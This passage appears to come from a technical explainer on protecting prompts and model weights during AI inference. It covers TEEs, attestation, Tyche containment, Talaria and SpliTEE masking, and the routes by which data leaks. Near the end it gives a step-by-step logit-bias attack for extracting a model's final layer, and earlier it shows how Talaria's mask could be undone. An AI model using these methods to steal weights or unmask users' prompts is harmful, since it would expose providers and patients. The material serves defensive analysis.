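The hospital does not have to trust Cohere as an operator, but Cohere also wrote the code inside the TEE, which sees every note, and the hospital runs Cohere's proxy on its own side. Cohere says outsiders can inspect and rebuild the code, though Kerner wrote at the launch that publication of the full serving stack was still a plan. The hospital can therefore fairly easily stop trusting the Cohere staff who operate the service, but it still has to trust Cohere's programmers unless somebody reads their code.

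The protection against the cloud company has a similar gap. Cohere acknowledges that the cloud platform supplies some low-level firmware and virtual devices as closed-source software, and that attestation can identify their version but doesn't let anyone audit them. On AMD machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, one measurement the customer's proxy checks is the fingerprint of Azure's own firmware. Biderman and colleagues designed their system so that users wouldn't have to trust the cloud company, but they demonstrated it on Azure, with closed-source Microsoft code in the virtual machine, and they say the demonstration required trust in Azure.

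Cohere says its design does not fully eliminate side channels in the TEE hardware or attacks by someone with deep physical access to it. It also says that observers can still see the timing and size of requests and which model the customer calls, and that the infrastructure operator can still shut the service down. NVIDIA's reference architecture has similar exclusions, but with Model Vault the machines are in a cloud company's building, so a physical attack threatens the hospital's notes.

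According to Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management*, when a vault runs on several machines, each machine shares its OHTTP keys with others that have passed attestation, so that any of them can answer any request. An attacker who extracts the keys from one machine should therefore be able to open requests addressed to the rest, until Cohere's software rotates the keys. The document also describes a separate setting, zero data retention, under which Cohere keeps no prompts or answers afterwards. It is separate because isolation does not stop the program inside the vault from storing them.

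Incidents at smaller providers give some idea of how such services fail in practice. Phala, which sells only TEE-based inference, was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter disconnected. Miller reports that the breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and he thinks a properly used TEE should have stopped the leak. NEAR AI, another such provider, was using its TEE when it was attacked the same month, but the attacker exploited software flaws to run malicious code inside it. Neither attack required breaking the chip. Miller knows of no professional audit of this software except a 2025 audit of dstack, a component that both companies build on. Two incidents at small companies are weak evidence of how well Cohere has done the same job.

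### Private clouds for consumers

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. At launch, Apple filled every role except data owner. It designed the chips, built the servers, trained the models, ran the service and wrote the software on the user's device. No separate lab or cloud company was involved, so the system had to protect users from Apple itself.

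Apple says the servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and that they delete each request after answering it. The user's device encrypts each request with the keys of particular servers, and only if those servers attest to running software that appears in a public log. The device shows that it may use the service by presenting a one-time credential, which Apple has signed without being able to link it to the user. Apple also publishes the server software for inspection, gives researchers a virtual environment to run it in, and provides source code for some of the security-critical parts.

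The check's weak point is that Apple also writes the program that performs it. If Apple wanted to read someone's requests, it could put altered server software in the public log, but this would be risky because researchers might notice it. Apple could also send altered software to the device, and someone who thinks Apple capable of that has little reason to rely on the check.

Meta's Private Processing provides AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so Meta normally has no readable copy, but an ordinary AI service would have given it one. Meta uses TEEs and OHTTP to avoid that. Trail of Bits examined the system's design and code, and its findings on old attestation reports and user-specific keys concern steps that a user would never see. It also reported, as a high-severity problem, that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's software to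 confirm that it matched the source code. The audit is good evidence that expert review improves such a system. It also gives reason to be wary of services that have had no review, because Meta got parts of the protocol wrong despite having skilled engineers and ample money.

Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, so Google, like Apple, fills nearly every role. The security consultancy NCC Group assessed the system before the launch and found several faults in the attestation code. It also found that an attacker could sometimes use timing to work out who had sent a request through the relay, which Google considered a low risk because so many users share the system. Overall, NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the exposure of user data, unless Google as an organisation decided otherwise. That exception matters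 a great deal to anyone who considers Google an adversary. At the launch, Google published a summary of the audit but no source code.

### Confer and OpenAI's Private Inference

Confer, a chat service from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, runs open-weight models in a TEE and publishes its server code. Before sending a message, the user's device compares the TEE's attestation with the published releases. Outsiders can therefore examine the program that reads the prompts and check the claim that it is running. Confer still depends on the chip makers and on someone actually making these checks.

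OpenAI is attempting something similar with proprietary frontier models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that the company had begun testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal reports that the feature is in alpha testing and that OpenAI first presented it in September. OpenAI says Private Inference uses attested confidential environments to keep prompts and answers from its own staff. A companion system, Private Safety Processing, checks for misuse without storing customer data.

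*迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design, the participating customers, the launch date or the price. Without the design, nobody outside the test can tell whether the customer's own software checks the attestation, who approves the code or where the encryption ends. The announcement shows that OpenAI accepts the principle that it should not have access to business customers' prompts, but whether it has achieved this is unknown.

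### When the weights need no protection

Apple, Google and Cohere each serve their own models, so none of these services has to hide weights from the party that runs the model. Cohere promises in its documentation to protect prompts and responses. It describes keys for memory and for requests, but none for an encrypted file of weights.

With open weights, there is no model secret to protect. Biderman and colleagues used one such model, Google's Gemma 3, in their demonstration, and Tinfoil sells TEE-based access to open-weight models for customers who lack the hardware or expertise to host them. Open weights simplify the design because the provider can load them from an ordinary disk, with no key broker to decide who may decrypt them. The provider can also publish everything that goes into the TEE, including the model's architecture. The measurement can include a hash of the weights, so the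 hospital could confirm that it is getting the model it chose and not a cheaper substitute.

This limits the hospital's choice of model. If the hospital needs a proprietary model, and the lab runs it on rented machines, the lab will also want protection from the cloud company.

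## Protecting both secrets at once

When a lab serves a proprietary model from a rented cloud, protecting only the weights or only the notes leaves somebody exposed. Ghosn, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Tyche*, describe the case in which nobody is willing to accept that, and call it full mutual distrust. The user does not trust the model owner or the cloud company with prompts, the model owner does not trust the user or the cloud company with weights, and the cloud company trusts neither of its customers. For the hospital, the lab and the cloud company, that makes six separate fears:

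| Who is afraid | Of whom | What it fears | Does one shared TEE prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Cloud company | It reads the notes in memory or on the network | Yes |
| Hospital | Lab | Its software copies the notes and sends them out | No |
| Lab | Cloud company | It copies the weights from memory or disk | Yes |
| Lab | Hospital | It copies the weights from the machine that serves it | Only if the hospital has no control inside the TEE |
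| Cloud company | Hospital | Its software breaks out onto the host or won't give resources back | No |
| Cloud company | Lab | The same, with proprietary code that the cloud company cannot inspect | No |

The cloud company has to protect the other tenants on the same machines and keep its hypervisor running. Ghosn and colleagues assume that an attacker can rent part of a machine and run any code there. The attacker might attack the isolation software through the software's own commands, reconfigure devices, or tamper with interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop one task and switch to another. The attacker might also refuse to give back memory and processor cores when the cloud company tries to reclaim them.

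Hardware isolation leaves the cloud provider somewhat worse off, because the provider can no longer inspect a tenant's memory for malware. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, cite earlier research on malware that used an Intel enclave to conceal attacks on the processor's cache. (An enclave is a small TEE that usually holds one program instead of a whole virtual machine.) They propose letting the provider refuse to start anything except a minimal software stack it has approved in advance, which protects the provider without showing it any plaintext.

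### Why one shared TEE is not enough

Suppose the cloud company starts one confidential virtual machine, and the hospital and the lab each check its attestation before sending in their secrets. The cloud company can't read those secrets. But the lab's inference software runs inside the machine and has to read the notes to summarise them. If the software has a network connection, it can send the summary to the hospital and a copy of the notes to the lab, and the hardware can't distinguish between the two transmissions.

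Changing who controls the virtual machine only changes whose secrets are exposed. If the hospital administers it, the hospital can cut off the network connection, but its administrators can then read the lab's weights from inside the machine. If the lab administers it, the weights are safe but the hospital's notes are exposed.

Two TEEs, one for the hospital and one for the lab, look more promising. Each could attest to the other, and the hospital's TEE could then send the notes encrypted. Ghosn and colleagues point out that this keeps the hospital away from the weights but does not limit what the lab's TEE does with the notes once it has them. The hospital could ask for the code and have it inspected, but Ghosn and colleagues consider that unrealistic when the TEE contains proprietary code, a full operating system or software that changes often, all of which are likely here.

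The hospital has two remaining technical options. It can let the lab's code read the notes but block every way the code could send them elsewhere, or it can arrange the computation so that the lab's machines never receive the notes in readable form.

### Containing the lab's code

Containment puts a sandbox around software that is already isolated from outsiders, limiting what the software can reach and where it can send data. Hunt, Zhu and colleagues presented an early system of this kind, Ryoan, in 2016. It ran untrusted programs on secret data inside enclaves, which kept the machine's owner out, and used sandboxes to stop the programs from leaking the data. Chiron (2018) applied the idea to machine learning as a service. It ran the service operator's secret model-building code on a customer's training data inside an enclave, where a Ryoan sandbox stopped the code from sending the data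 out.

A cloud customer could try to build something similar from existing parts. In one version that Ghosn and colleagues describe, the hospital would rent a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX. A small monitor program inside it would create an enclave for the lab's software, and a sandboxing tool such as Google's gVisor would surround that enclave. The hospital would have to check every layer, including the monitor, which might give the lab's enclave a hidden way around the sandbox.

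The parts are also hard to combine. Veil creates enclaves on AMD machines, while Erebor creates sandboxes on Intel ones. Veil and another system, Verismo, both need the top privilege level inside an AMD virtual machine, so a customer can't run them together. Intel TDX allows at most three partitions inside a virtual machine and doesn't allow Intel's older SGX enclaves there.

Tyche replaces these layers with a single security monitor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware at the highest privilege level. Everything else on the machine, including the cloud company's hypervisor, runs in a security domain. The monitor controls which memory, cores and devices each domain may use by issuing capabilities, unforgeable tokens that grant access to a resource.

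A domain can create a child domain and give it access to part of its own memory by aliasing or carving. If it aliases a region, parent and child can both use it. If it carves a region out, the parent loses access, and the child has exclusive access as long as nobody has shared the region before. Once the parent seals the child, the child can run, but the parent can no longer change its starting state or permissions. The parent can always take the memory back, so the cloud company keeps control of its hardware. The parent can also set the region up so that the monitor wipes it before the parent gets it back.

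### The path of a patient note through Tyche

For the hospital example there would be three domains. The cloud company's domain holds its Linux hypervisor. It creates the hospital's domain, a confidential virtual machine, and the hospital's domain creates the lab's domain, an enclave for the model and the software that runs it. The domains have access to four kinds of memory:

| Memory | Cloud company's domain | Hospital's domain | Lab's domain | Contents |
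|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by cloud company and hospital | Yes | Yes | No | Encrypted notes, summaries and weights in transit |
| Hospital's own | No | Yes | No | Readable notes and summaries |
| Shared by hospital and lab | No | Yes | Yes | Readable notes and summaries, encrypted weights on their way in |
| Lab's own | No | No | Yes | Readable weights |

No memory connects the lab's domain to the cloud company's, and the lab's domain has no network or file access. A note travels like this:

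1. The hospital's staff send the encrypted note over the cloud company's network. It lands in the memory that the cloud company and the hospital's domain share.
2. The hospital's domain copies the note into its own memory and decrypts it.
3. It places the readable note in the memory that it shares with the lab's domain.
4. The lab's software reads the note, runs the model and writes the summary into the same shared memory.
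5. The hospital's domain encrypts the summary and passes it to the cloud company's network.

The lab's software can process the note in any way, but it can send the result only to the hospital. The weights enter by the same route, encrypted, and the lab's domain decrypts them in its own memory, which the hospital cannot read. So the lab can keep its code secret and change it every week, and the hospital doesn't have to trust that code.

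Each party uses attestation to check the protections it relies on. A Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records what a computer loaded at start-up, attests to the monitor and its signing key. The monitor then signs a report on each domain, listing its memory regions, whether each is shared or exclusive, and the domain's permissions.

- The cloud company confirms that it can still reclaim its resources and that it handles the interrupts.
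- The hospital confirms that the cloud company cannot read its domain, and that the lab's domain can communicate only with the hospital's.
- The lab confirms that its domain runs in exclusive memory before it supplies the encrypted model.
- The hospital and the lab both confirm that interrupts do not expose their data and that the monitor wipes memory before the cloud company gets it back.

The check on interrupts is needed because an interrupt stops a program partway, leaving values from the computation in the processor's registers. Tyche's report lists which registers the parent domain may read at that moment. The hospital can call the lab's domain contained only if the report also shows that all of the lab's memory came from the hospital's exclusive memory, and that the lab's domain cannot send or receive capabilities after sealing. Otherwise the lab's code could acquire a new channel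 later.

### What containment costs

Ghosn and colleagues ran this arrangement with a small Llama 3.2 model of about one billion parameters in place of the lab's proprietary one. Generating text took about 2% longer than on the same machine running ordinary Linux. The model ran ten times as fast under Tyche as in an SGX enclave, but the enclave was at a disadvantage because the machine's first-generation SGX had only 94 MB of protected memory and the model needed about 4 GB. Ghosn and colleagues expect newer versions of SGX to do better.

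Sharing memory directly also saves time. Two TEEs normally have to exchange data through untrusted memory, so they encrypt, copy and check everything they pass. Ghosn and colleagues measured the added delay at 20 microseconds for 1 KB and about a quarter of a second for 100 MB. The hospital wouldn't notice this delay with a typed note, but it might with a large batch of scans.

The 2% figure comes from a desktop processor with no GPU, and Ghosn and colleagues leave secure GPU access to future work. It also excludes the overhead of memory encryption, because Tyche controls access to memory without encrypting it. Someone who could read the memory chips directly would find both secrets in plaintext. Ghosn and colleagues exclude physical attacks and say that hardware encryption could be added. Tyche also offers little protection against side channels beyond clearing some processor state when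 switching between domains. This matters more here than usual because the lab's code is untrusted and could leak data on purpose, for instance by varying the length of its summaries in a pattern that someone watching the encrypted traffic could decode.

The design has another drawback that the benchmark doesn't measure. Because the lab's domain sits inside the hospital's, every customer needs its own copy of the model in memory. A domain that served several hospitals could retain one hospital's notes and reveal them to another. Huang and colleagues call one copy per customer unscalable and economically impractical for large models. It is less of an obstacle for a customer big enough to keep its own machines busy, and Cohere already sells vaults that serve one customer each.

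The cloud company would also have to run Tyche underneath its own hypervisor, giving up the highest privilege level on its machines. Ghosn and colleagues doubt that Intel would allow anyone to build Tyche into the protected module that runs TDX. They suggest running it inside a TDX virtual machine instead, where it could manage only three inner partitions. That would be enough for one hospital and one lab, but Tyche would lose the machine-wide control that distinguishes it from the systems it is meant to replace.

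### Splitting the computation

The alternative is to keep readable notes off the lab's machines. A TEE handles every step that would reveal the prompt, and ordinary GPUs do the heavy multiplication by the weights. Tramèr and Boneh introduced this approach in 2019 with Slalom, a system for older kinds of neural network.

The method works because multiplication distributes over addition. Suppose the TEE needs to compute 3 × 5, where 3 comes from a patient note and 5 is a weight. It adds a secret mask of 100 to the 3 and sends 103 to the GPU, which returns 515. The TEE subtracts 500, the mask times the weight, and is left with 15. The GPU does the multiplication without receiving the 3.

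In a language model, the TEE adds a random mask M to the matrix E that represents the text so far, and sends E + M to the GPU. The GPU multiplies this by the weights W and returns EW + MW, and the TEE subtracts MW to get EW. The method works only for linear operations such as matrix multiplication. Nonlinear steps, such as the softmax function that decides how much attention each token pays to the others, have to stay in the TEE because it could not remove the mask afterwards.

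Some party must still compute MW, which requires both the weights and the mask, and the GPU must not see the mask. The two 2026 designs differ mainly in how they compute MW.

### Talaria

Huang and colleagues, at Peking University, Tencent and Macau University, call their system Talaria. The customer's confidential virtual machine holds the prompt, the KV cache and the answer. It performs normalisation, attention scores and the choice of each new token. The provider's GPUs hold the weight matrices and perform the multiplications. The virtual machine gets MW without ever holding W, in four steps:

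1. At set-up, the virtual machine generates a matrix P and sends it to the GPU. P has m rows, and m is smaller than d, the number of values the model uses to represent each token. The GPU returns PW.
2. For each new token, the virtual machine draws a fresh secret matrix S and uses SP as the mask.
3. It sends E + SP to the GPU, which returns EW + SPW.
4. It multiplies S by the stored PW, subtracts the result and is left with EW.

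Huang and colleagues tested Talaria against three published attacks that try to reconstruct text from a model's intermediate values. One of their four datasets consisted of patient notes, which fits the hospital case. The most effective attack recovered 98.6% of the tokens in those notes without protection and 1.5% with Talaria. The average over all four datasets fell from 97.6% to 1.3% for prompts and from 97.5% to 1.25% for answers. A rival method that disguises words in the prompt before sending it left about 84% of the tokens in the patient notes recoverable.

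The published protocol seems to have a flaw that the tests would not have found. The provider knows P, and because P has fewer rows than columns, the provider can calculate nonzero vectors v for which Pv is zero. Multiplying the masked data by such a vector removes the mask, since (E + SP)v = Ev + S(Pv) = Ev. In the first layer, each row of E depends only on which token it represents. The provider owns the model, so it could calculate this product for every token in the vocabulary and look for a match.

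Huang and colleagues warn in an appendix that a mask must not be confined to a publicly known part of the space, because an attacker could then recover information exactly. They mention other kinds of mask that would avoid this, but the mask in the four steps is confined in that way. Making m equal to d would fix the problem but expose the weights, because PW gives the customer m equations for the d unknown numbers in each column of W, and d independent equations are enough to solve for them. Unless the software differs from the description, Talaria cannot hide both secrets with this mask. The low reconstruction rates show only that three general-purpose attacks failed to exploit the weakness.

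Keeping the weights secret requires further conditions. The provider must never issue a second set of PW, because a customer with PW for several different matrices P could combine the equations. The customer must also be kept out of its own virtual machine while it runs, because the program inside has both E and EW in readable form, and enough such pairs would reveal W. Huang and colleagues therefore have the provider check the virtual machine too, and they remove debugging tools and general mathematical software. They describe the machine as controlled by the customer, although the customer can't look inside. The virtual machine probably still contains some learned values, since it converts tokens into their initial numerical form, which normally requires a learned table.

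Talaria has one clear advantage over an ordinary TEE service. The program that reads the notes contains almost nothing the lab needs to hide, so the lab could publish it for the hospital to inspect.

### SpliTEE

*SpliTEE*, from Macquarie University, solves the problem of MW differently. The provider gives its weights to the TEE as well as to the GPU, so the TEE can calculate the product itself. It does this in advance, stores each mask with its matching correction in a noise bank, and uses each entry only once. The slow multiplication still runs on the TEE's processor, but not while the user is waiting. A service that ran at full load all day would have to keep refilling the bank.

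The masks are random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Their scale is set using differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what an observer can learn about any single item of data, in this case one token of the prompt. A smaller value of the privacy parameter, ε, means more noise and stronger protection. At ε = 1, an observer who saw one masked vector and had to guess which of two equally likely tokens produced it would be right at most about 69% of the time. At ε = 10, that limit rises to nearly 100%.

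More noise also means more rounding error. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding a large mask and later subtracting it does not restore exactly the same value. The researchers measured the effect by generating 200 tokens for each of 100 prompts and comparing the results with those of the unprotected model:

| Masking | Outputs identical to the original | Similarity in meaning |
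|---|---|---|
| ε = 10 | 100% | 100% |
| ε = 1 | 84% | 99.7% |
| ε about 0.08 on average | 10% | 95.6% |
| Slalom, adapted to language models | 0% | 93.1% |

Slalom avoids rounding error by first converting everything to whole numbers, which changes the model's output. Huang and colleagues' proof for Talaria also converts the data to whole numbers, which makes it harder to accept their claim that Talaria combines strong masks with exactly unchanged answers. A finer conversion than Slalom's would change the output less.

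The down projection, a multiplication at the end of each layer, needed so much noise that rounding errors drastically changed the model's output, so the researchers kept that multiplication in the TEE.

Masking is necessary, because a model trained to reconstruct prompts did so with almost 80% accuracy when the GPU received unmasked data. With the noise added, the same attack recovered no more of the prompt than an unrelated prompt would contain. The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests, because it covers only a single exchange with the GPU. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each token goes through 168 masked multiplications in the layers. Under the paper's rule for combining exchanges, ε = 1 per exchange becomes roughly 130 for a 100-token prompt, which guarantees nothing. The researchers acknowledge that they do not add up the exchanges, because doing so would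 require an overwhelming amount of noise. The evidence that SpliTEE protects the notes is therefore the failed attack, and a better attack could succeed.

### A provider that follows the rules

Both designs assume an honest-but-curious provider, one that follows the protocol but looks at the data. Huang and colleagues justify this by the provider's reputation, since customers would leave if they caught it tampering. But customers would have trouble detecting tampering in these designs. *SpliTEE* leaves out Slalom's quick test that the GPU had multiplied correctly, so a faulty or malicious GPU could return wrong numbers and corrupt a patient summary without anyone noticing. Concern for the provider's reputation also wouldn't deter an intruder who has taken over its server.

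The assumption also treats two of the three parties as one. In both papers, a single provider owns the model and the machines, and the weights are unprotected on its GPUs. This suits a lab with its own datacentre. If the lab rents its machines, the cloud company can copy the weights from the GPU, which is one of the six fears. To prevent this, the lab would have to isolate the GPU as well, which would remove most of the reason for splitting the computation.

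### The cost of putting everything in a TEE

Splitting is meant to avoid the slowdown of running a whole model inside a TEE. In the *SpliTEE* tests, the full model in an Intel TDX virtual machine took 14 times as long as on an unprotected GPU, and the split version took 8.4 times as long. To generate 800 tokens with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full TDX version took almost 83 seconds and the split version at most 36.

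Most of that 14-fold slowdown comes from running the model on a general-purpose processor instead of a GPU. Without TDX, the same model on the same processor already took 13 times as long as on the GPU, so TDX's isolation added only about 8% to the running time.

The 2025 study *Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, found much the same. On a single processor, TDX lowered throughput by 5.5% to 10.7% and the older SGX enclaves by 4.8% to 6.2%. A whole document-search system running with its database inside TDX was 6% to 7% slower, which is relevant if the hospital wants the model to look things up in its records. (The researchers worked independently of NVIDIA, but Intel supplied hardware and some support.)

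Overheads rose when a model needed two processors. TDX then lowered throughput by 12% to 24%, partly because the hardware encrypts everything that passes between the processors. SGX's overheads reached 230%, mainly because its software placed data in the wrong processor's memory.

On an H100 GPU in confidential mode, the performance loss was between 4.4% and 7.5% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and it shrank as the GPU handled more or longer requests. With few simultaneous requests, renting the confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much per token as renting an Intel processor with TDX. The Intel processor's cost advantage was gone by 128 simultaneous requests, and it disappeared sooner with longer inputs, so the GPU would be better suited to long patient records. Linking several confidential H100 machines was a bigger problem because the protection cut their connection speed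 from 40 GB per second to about 3 GB per second.

In NVIDIA's own 2026 benchmark of its Blackwell chips, throughput fell slightly and each output token took up to about 8% longer. The losses were greatest with 128 simultaneous short requests, so the slowdown did not simply shrink as load increased, unlike on the H100. NVIDIA says it also measured the delay before the first token, but its results table has no figures for it.

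The measurements use different models, machines and baselines, so they show orders of magnitude better than they rank the systems:

| Design | Test | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in TDX | Llama 2, one processor | 5.5–10.7% lower throughput | Same processor, no isolation |
| Whole model in TDX | Llama 2, two processors | 12–24% lower throughput | Same processors, no isolation |
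| Whole model on a confidential H100 | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.4–7.5% lower throughput | Same type of GPU, no isolation |
| Whole model on confidential Blackwell GPUs (vendor's figures) | Qwen, 397 billion parameters | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput | Same GPUs, no isolation |
| Containment with Tyche | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters, no GPU | About 2% slower | Same processor, ordinary Linux |
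| Split computation with SpliTEE | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 8.4 times as long | Unprotected GPU |

Huang and colleagues ran Talaria on H800 GPUs with models of up to 70 billion parameters and found it faster than giving each customer a full copy of the model in its own virtual machine. But like that approach, it cannot process several customers' prompts together, as ordinary services do to save time.

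The case for splitting was stronger when few GPUs had a confidential mode. *SpliTEE* describes the feature as available on only one very high-end commercial GPU, but NVIDIA now lists several Blackwell models, including the RTX PRO 6000. If the hospital's provider has such GPUs, a loss of a few per cent is far easier to accept than an eightfold delay. Splitting is still useful on older chips or those from other makers, and for customers who do not trust NVIDIA's closed design.

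However, a confidential GPU does not confine the lab's own code. Of these designs, only Tyche is built to address all six fears, and its test covered only a small model on a desktop processor.

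## Where prompts, outputs and weights can still be read

Hardware isolation protects a patient note only inside the TEE, and the note passes through several other machines on its way there and back. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary and the hospital buys the lab's model through the cloud company's API. The request goes from the hospital's computers to a gateway, and a load balancer then picks a machine to handle it. That machine's host software passes the request to the confidential virtual machine, which runs the model on the GPU. The summary returns by the same route.

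The table shows who can get a readable copy at each hop, assuming the hardware works as its makers describe and the program inside sends out only the summary.

| Hop | Note and summary, if encryption ends at the gateway | Note and summary, if encryption ends inside the TEE | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's computers | Hospital | Hospital | Not present |
| Gateway | Cloud company | Nobody | Not present |
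| Load balancer | Cloud company | Nobody | Not present |
| Host software and disks | Cloud company | Nobody | Nobody (encrypted file) |
| TEE on the main processor | Only the inference program | Only the inference program | Only the inference program |
| Link to the GPU | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| GPU | Only the inference program | Only the inference program | Only the inference program |

The table includes the main processor because it does more than pass data along. In the H100 system that Biderman and colleagues built, a program on the main processor turns the text into tokens, handles the weights and controls what the GPU computes, so both chips hold plaintext and need isolation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. The main processor would then forward ciphertext and not need a TEE.

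The weights arrive before the request, in an encrypted file that the cloud company can copy at any time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep a copy until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption. A thief who found an insecure backup of the weights elsewhere could read them immediately.

### The machine where encryption ends

If encryption ends at the cloud company's gateway, the cloud company can read the note and the summary, while the lab may see neither. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that re-encrypting the note for the last step into the TEE would then be pointless, because the cloud company has already had it in readable form.

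Whether the lab can read the notes depends on who runs the gateway. When the lab serves the model from rented machines, the gateway is usually the lab's own software on a rented virtual machine, so the lab can read every note. The cloud company can too, unless that virtual machine is also confidential. In NVIDIA's design for a customer's premises, the hospital controls the gateway. Decrypting requests there exposes the notes to the hospital's own administrators, which is a much smaller problem.

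If the hospital's notes stay encrypted until they are inside the TEE, neither the cloud company nor the lab can read them from outside. This makes the client more complicated, because the hospital's software has to check the attestation before it encrypts anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative: the hospital encrypts its notes through a KMS that lets only an attested TEE decrypt them. The hospital then relies on the KMS, and on whoever controls its rules, to do the check.

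### How plaintext leaves protected memory

A program inside the TEE can send out readable text even when the hardware works as designed and attestation succeeds. The routes below are ordinary features of inference services; code written to leak text deliberately is a separate problem.

| Route | Who gains | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Application logs | Whoever runs the log server, often the lab | Logging only error codes and counts, never text |
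| Crash reports | The lab, a software supplier or whoever can read the disk | Turning off memory dumps, or encrypting them to a key the hospital holds |
| Prompt caches | The cloud company if the cache leaves the TEE, other customers if they share it | Keeping the cache in protected memory, with a separate one for each customer |
| Document retrieval | Whoever runs the document store | Running the store inside a TEE or at the hospital |
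| Outside tools | The tool's operator | Blocking all destinations except approved ones |
| Stored conversations | Whoever runs the database and holds its key | Keeping the history at the hospital, or storing none |

Engineers log requests to trace faults, and if a log includes the text, they can read the note too. NVIDIA's design for the customer's premises does not block such logging, but its rules let the hospital decide what to log. When the lab runs the service, the lab normally decides. Cloud companies may also install management programs inside the virtual machines they rent out, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest omitting these programs.

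A crash report can expose more than a log because it may include a copy of the program's memory at the moment of failure, which could contain the note, the weights and the keys. The hardware stops the cloud company from copying the memory from outside, but the operating system inside the confidential virtual machine can still write a copy to disk. Accelerators also have memory dumps and performance counters, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect the software in the TEE to make sure these are off.

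A prompt cache stores the intermediate values a service has computed for a piece of text so that it can reuse them when other requests begin with the same text, for instance when a doctor asks five questions about one long patient record. In GPU memory these values have the same protection as everything else there, but a provider short of space might move them to ordinary host memory or a disk. The Talaria tests showed that an attacker can reconstruct nearly all the text of a patient note from unprotected intermediate values. If customers share a cache, one could also test guesses about what another has sent, because an answer starts sooner when the cache already holds the opening of the prompt.

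With document retrieval, the program searches a collection and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. It bases the search on the doctor's question, so whoever runs the collection can learn what the doctor wants to know and which records came back. Moving the database into the TEE would prevent this and, judging by the ETH Zurich tests, would slow the system only slightly.

Tool calls expose data to a fourth party, the tool's operator. Many services connect models to outside tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). If the model checks a drug interaction, the company that runs the drug database receives the names of the drugs, and perhaps more of the note, depending on what the model puts in its query. Encryption protects the query only in transit, so the company can read it.

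The usual remedy is to restrict the program to a list of approved destinations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that such a list can be too broad or fall out of date when the program changes. Even a good list doesn't limit what the model sends, so the hospital still has to trust every recipient on it. In a design like Tyche, the lab's program has no network access, so the hospital's own domain would have to make any network request and could inspect it first.

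A chat service that lets the doctor resume yesterday's conversation has to keep that conversation somewhere. The hospital's software could store the history and send it again with each new question, which uses more bandwidth but leaves nothing with the provider. If the provider stores the history, encryption protects it from the provider's staff only if they can't obtain the key.

These settings help the hospital only if attestation covers them. Otherwise, the service operator could pass the check with logging off and turn it on afterward.

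### What traffic reveals without decryption

Encryption hides the contents of a message, but its timing, its size and the choice of model stay visible. Cohere gives no estimate of how much these reveal. The cloud company and anyone watching the network can see when the hospital is busy and roughly how long each record is. If the hospital calls a model built for oncology, an observer can infer something about the patient from the model's name alone. Retrieval and tool calls reveal more, because an observer can see which outside service the TEE contacts after each question.

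Message sizes reveal more when a service streams the summary as the model generates it. Each packet may hold only one or a few tokens, so its size shows roughly how many characters they contain. Sending the whole summary at once would hide the length of individual words, but the doctor would wait longer for the first ones. Padding messages to a few standard sizes as well would hide most of the remaining size information but add network traffic. A provider that bills by the token still needs an exact count, even if padding hides it from anyone watching the network.

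Similar clues can expose part of a model's architecture that the lab wants to hide. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wei and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker on the same server as a language model could work out the sizes of all its hidden layers.

### Recovering one layer from a model's answers

Carlini and colleagues recovered part of the weights of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, without access to the server. They sent queries through the public API, as any paying customer could, and spent $4 on ada and $12 on babbage.

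They used the last step of a language model. Before choosing a token, the model has a list of h numbers that represents the text so far. It multiplies this list by a weight matrix W to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h. A model might have 100,000 tokens and an h of only 2,048, so its 100,000 scores all derive from 2,048 numbers. The attack works like this:

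1. The attacker sends many different prompts and collects the full list of scores for each.
2. The first h lists are normally independent of each other. Every later list is a combination of earlier ones, so counting the independent lists reveals h, the width of the model.
3. A standard decomposition of the collected lists then gives W multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. This is the layer itself, except for a change of coordinates that the answers cannot settle.

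OpenAI's API returned scores, in the form of log-probabilities, for only the five most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The researchers used logit bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token and subtracted the boost. At four tokens per query, a complete list of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. The whole attack on ada took fewer than 20 million queries, which cost so little because each one was only a few tokens long.

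OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the results. The researchers also found the width of three other models, including two versions of GPT-3.5, but did not extract their final layers. They estimated that extracting the final layer would cost about $2,000 for one GPT-3.5 model and $8,000 for the other.

The attack recovered only one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others, because the nonlinear steps between layers break the method. They knew of no immediate practical use for the recovered layer, and a thief with only this matrix could not run the model. Still, it was the first precise information anyone had extracted from a deployed model of this kind. Finlayson and colleagues independently found the same weakness.

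Isolation makes no difference to this attack, because the service itself sends the scores out of the TEE to customers, and the attacker is a customer. The defence has to limit what the service sends.

After the researchers reported the flaw, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing logit bias stops the attack, but customers have legitimate uses for that feature, such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. Preventing customers from combining logit bias with log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times as expensive, but an attacker can still adjust the bias until the model outputs a different token, and infer the scores from that. Adding enough noise to the scores also stops the attack, but it can make the model less useful.

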